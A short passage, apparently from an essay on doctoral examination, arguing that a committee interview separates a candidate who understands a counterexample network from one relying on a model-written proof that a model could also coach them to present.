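Rybin, who is finishing his doctorate, would have no trouble with such an interview, because anyone who has checked the eight routings can explain in a couple of minutes why the network disproves the conjecture. A candidate with a hundred-page proof from a model would find it much harder. But a model could coach that candidate, so the committee would have to ask questions that nobody can prepare for by memorising a short talk.
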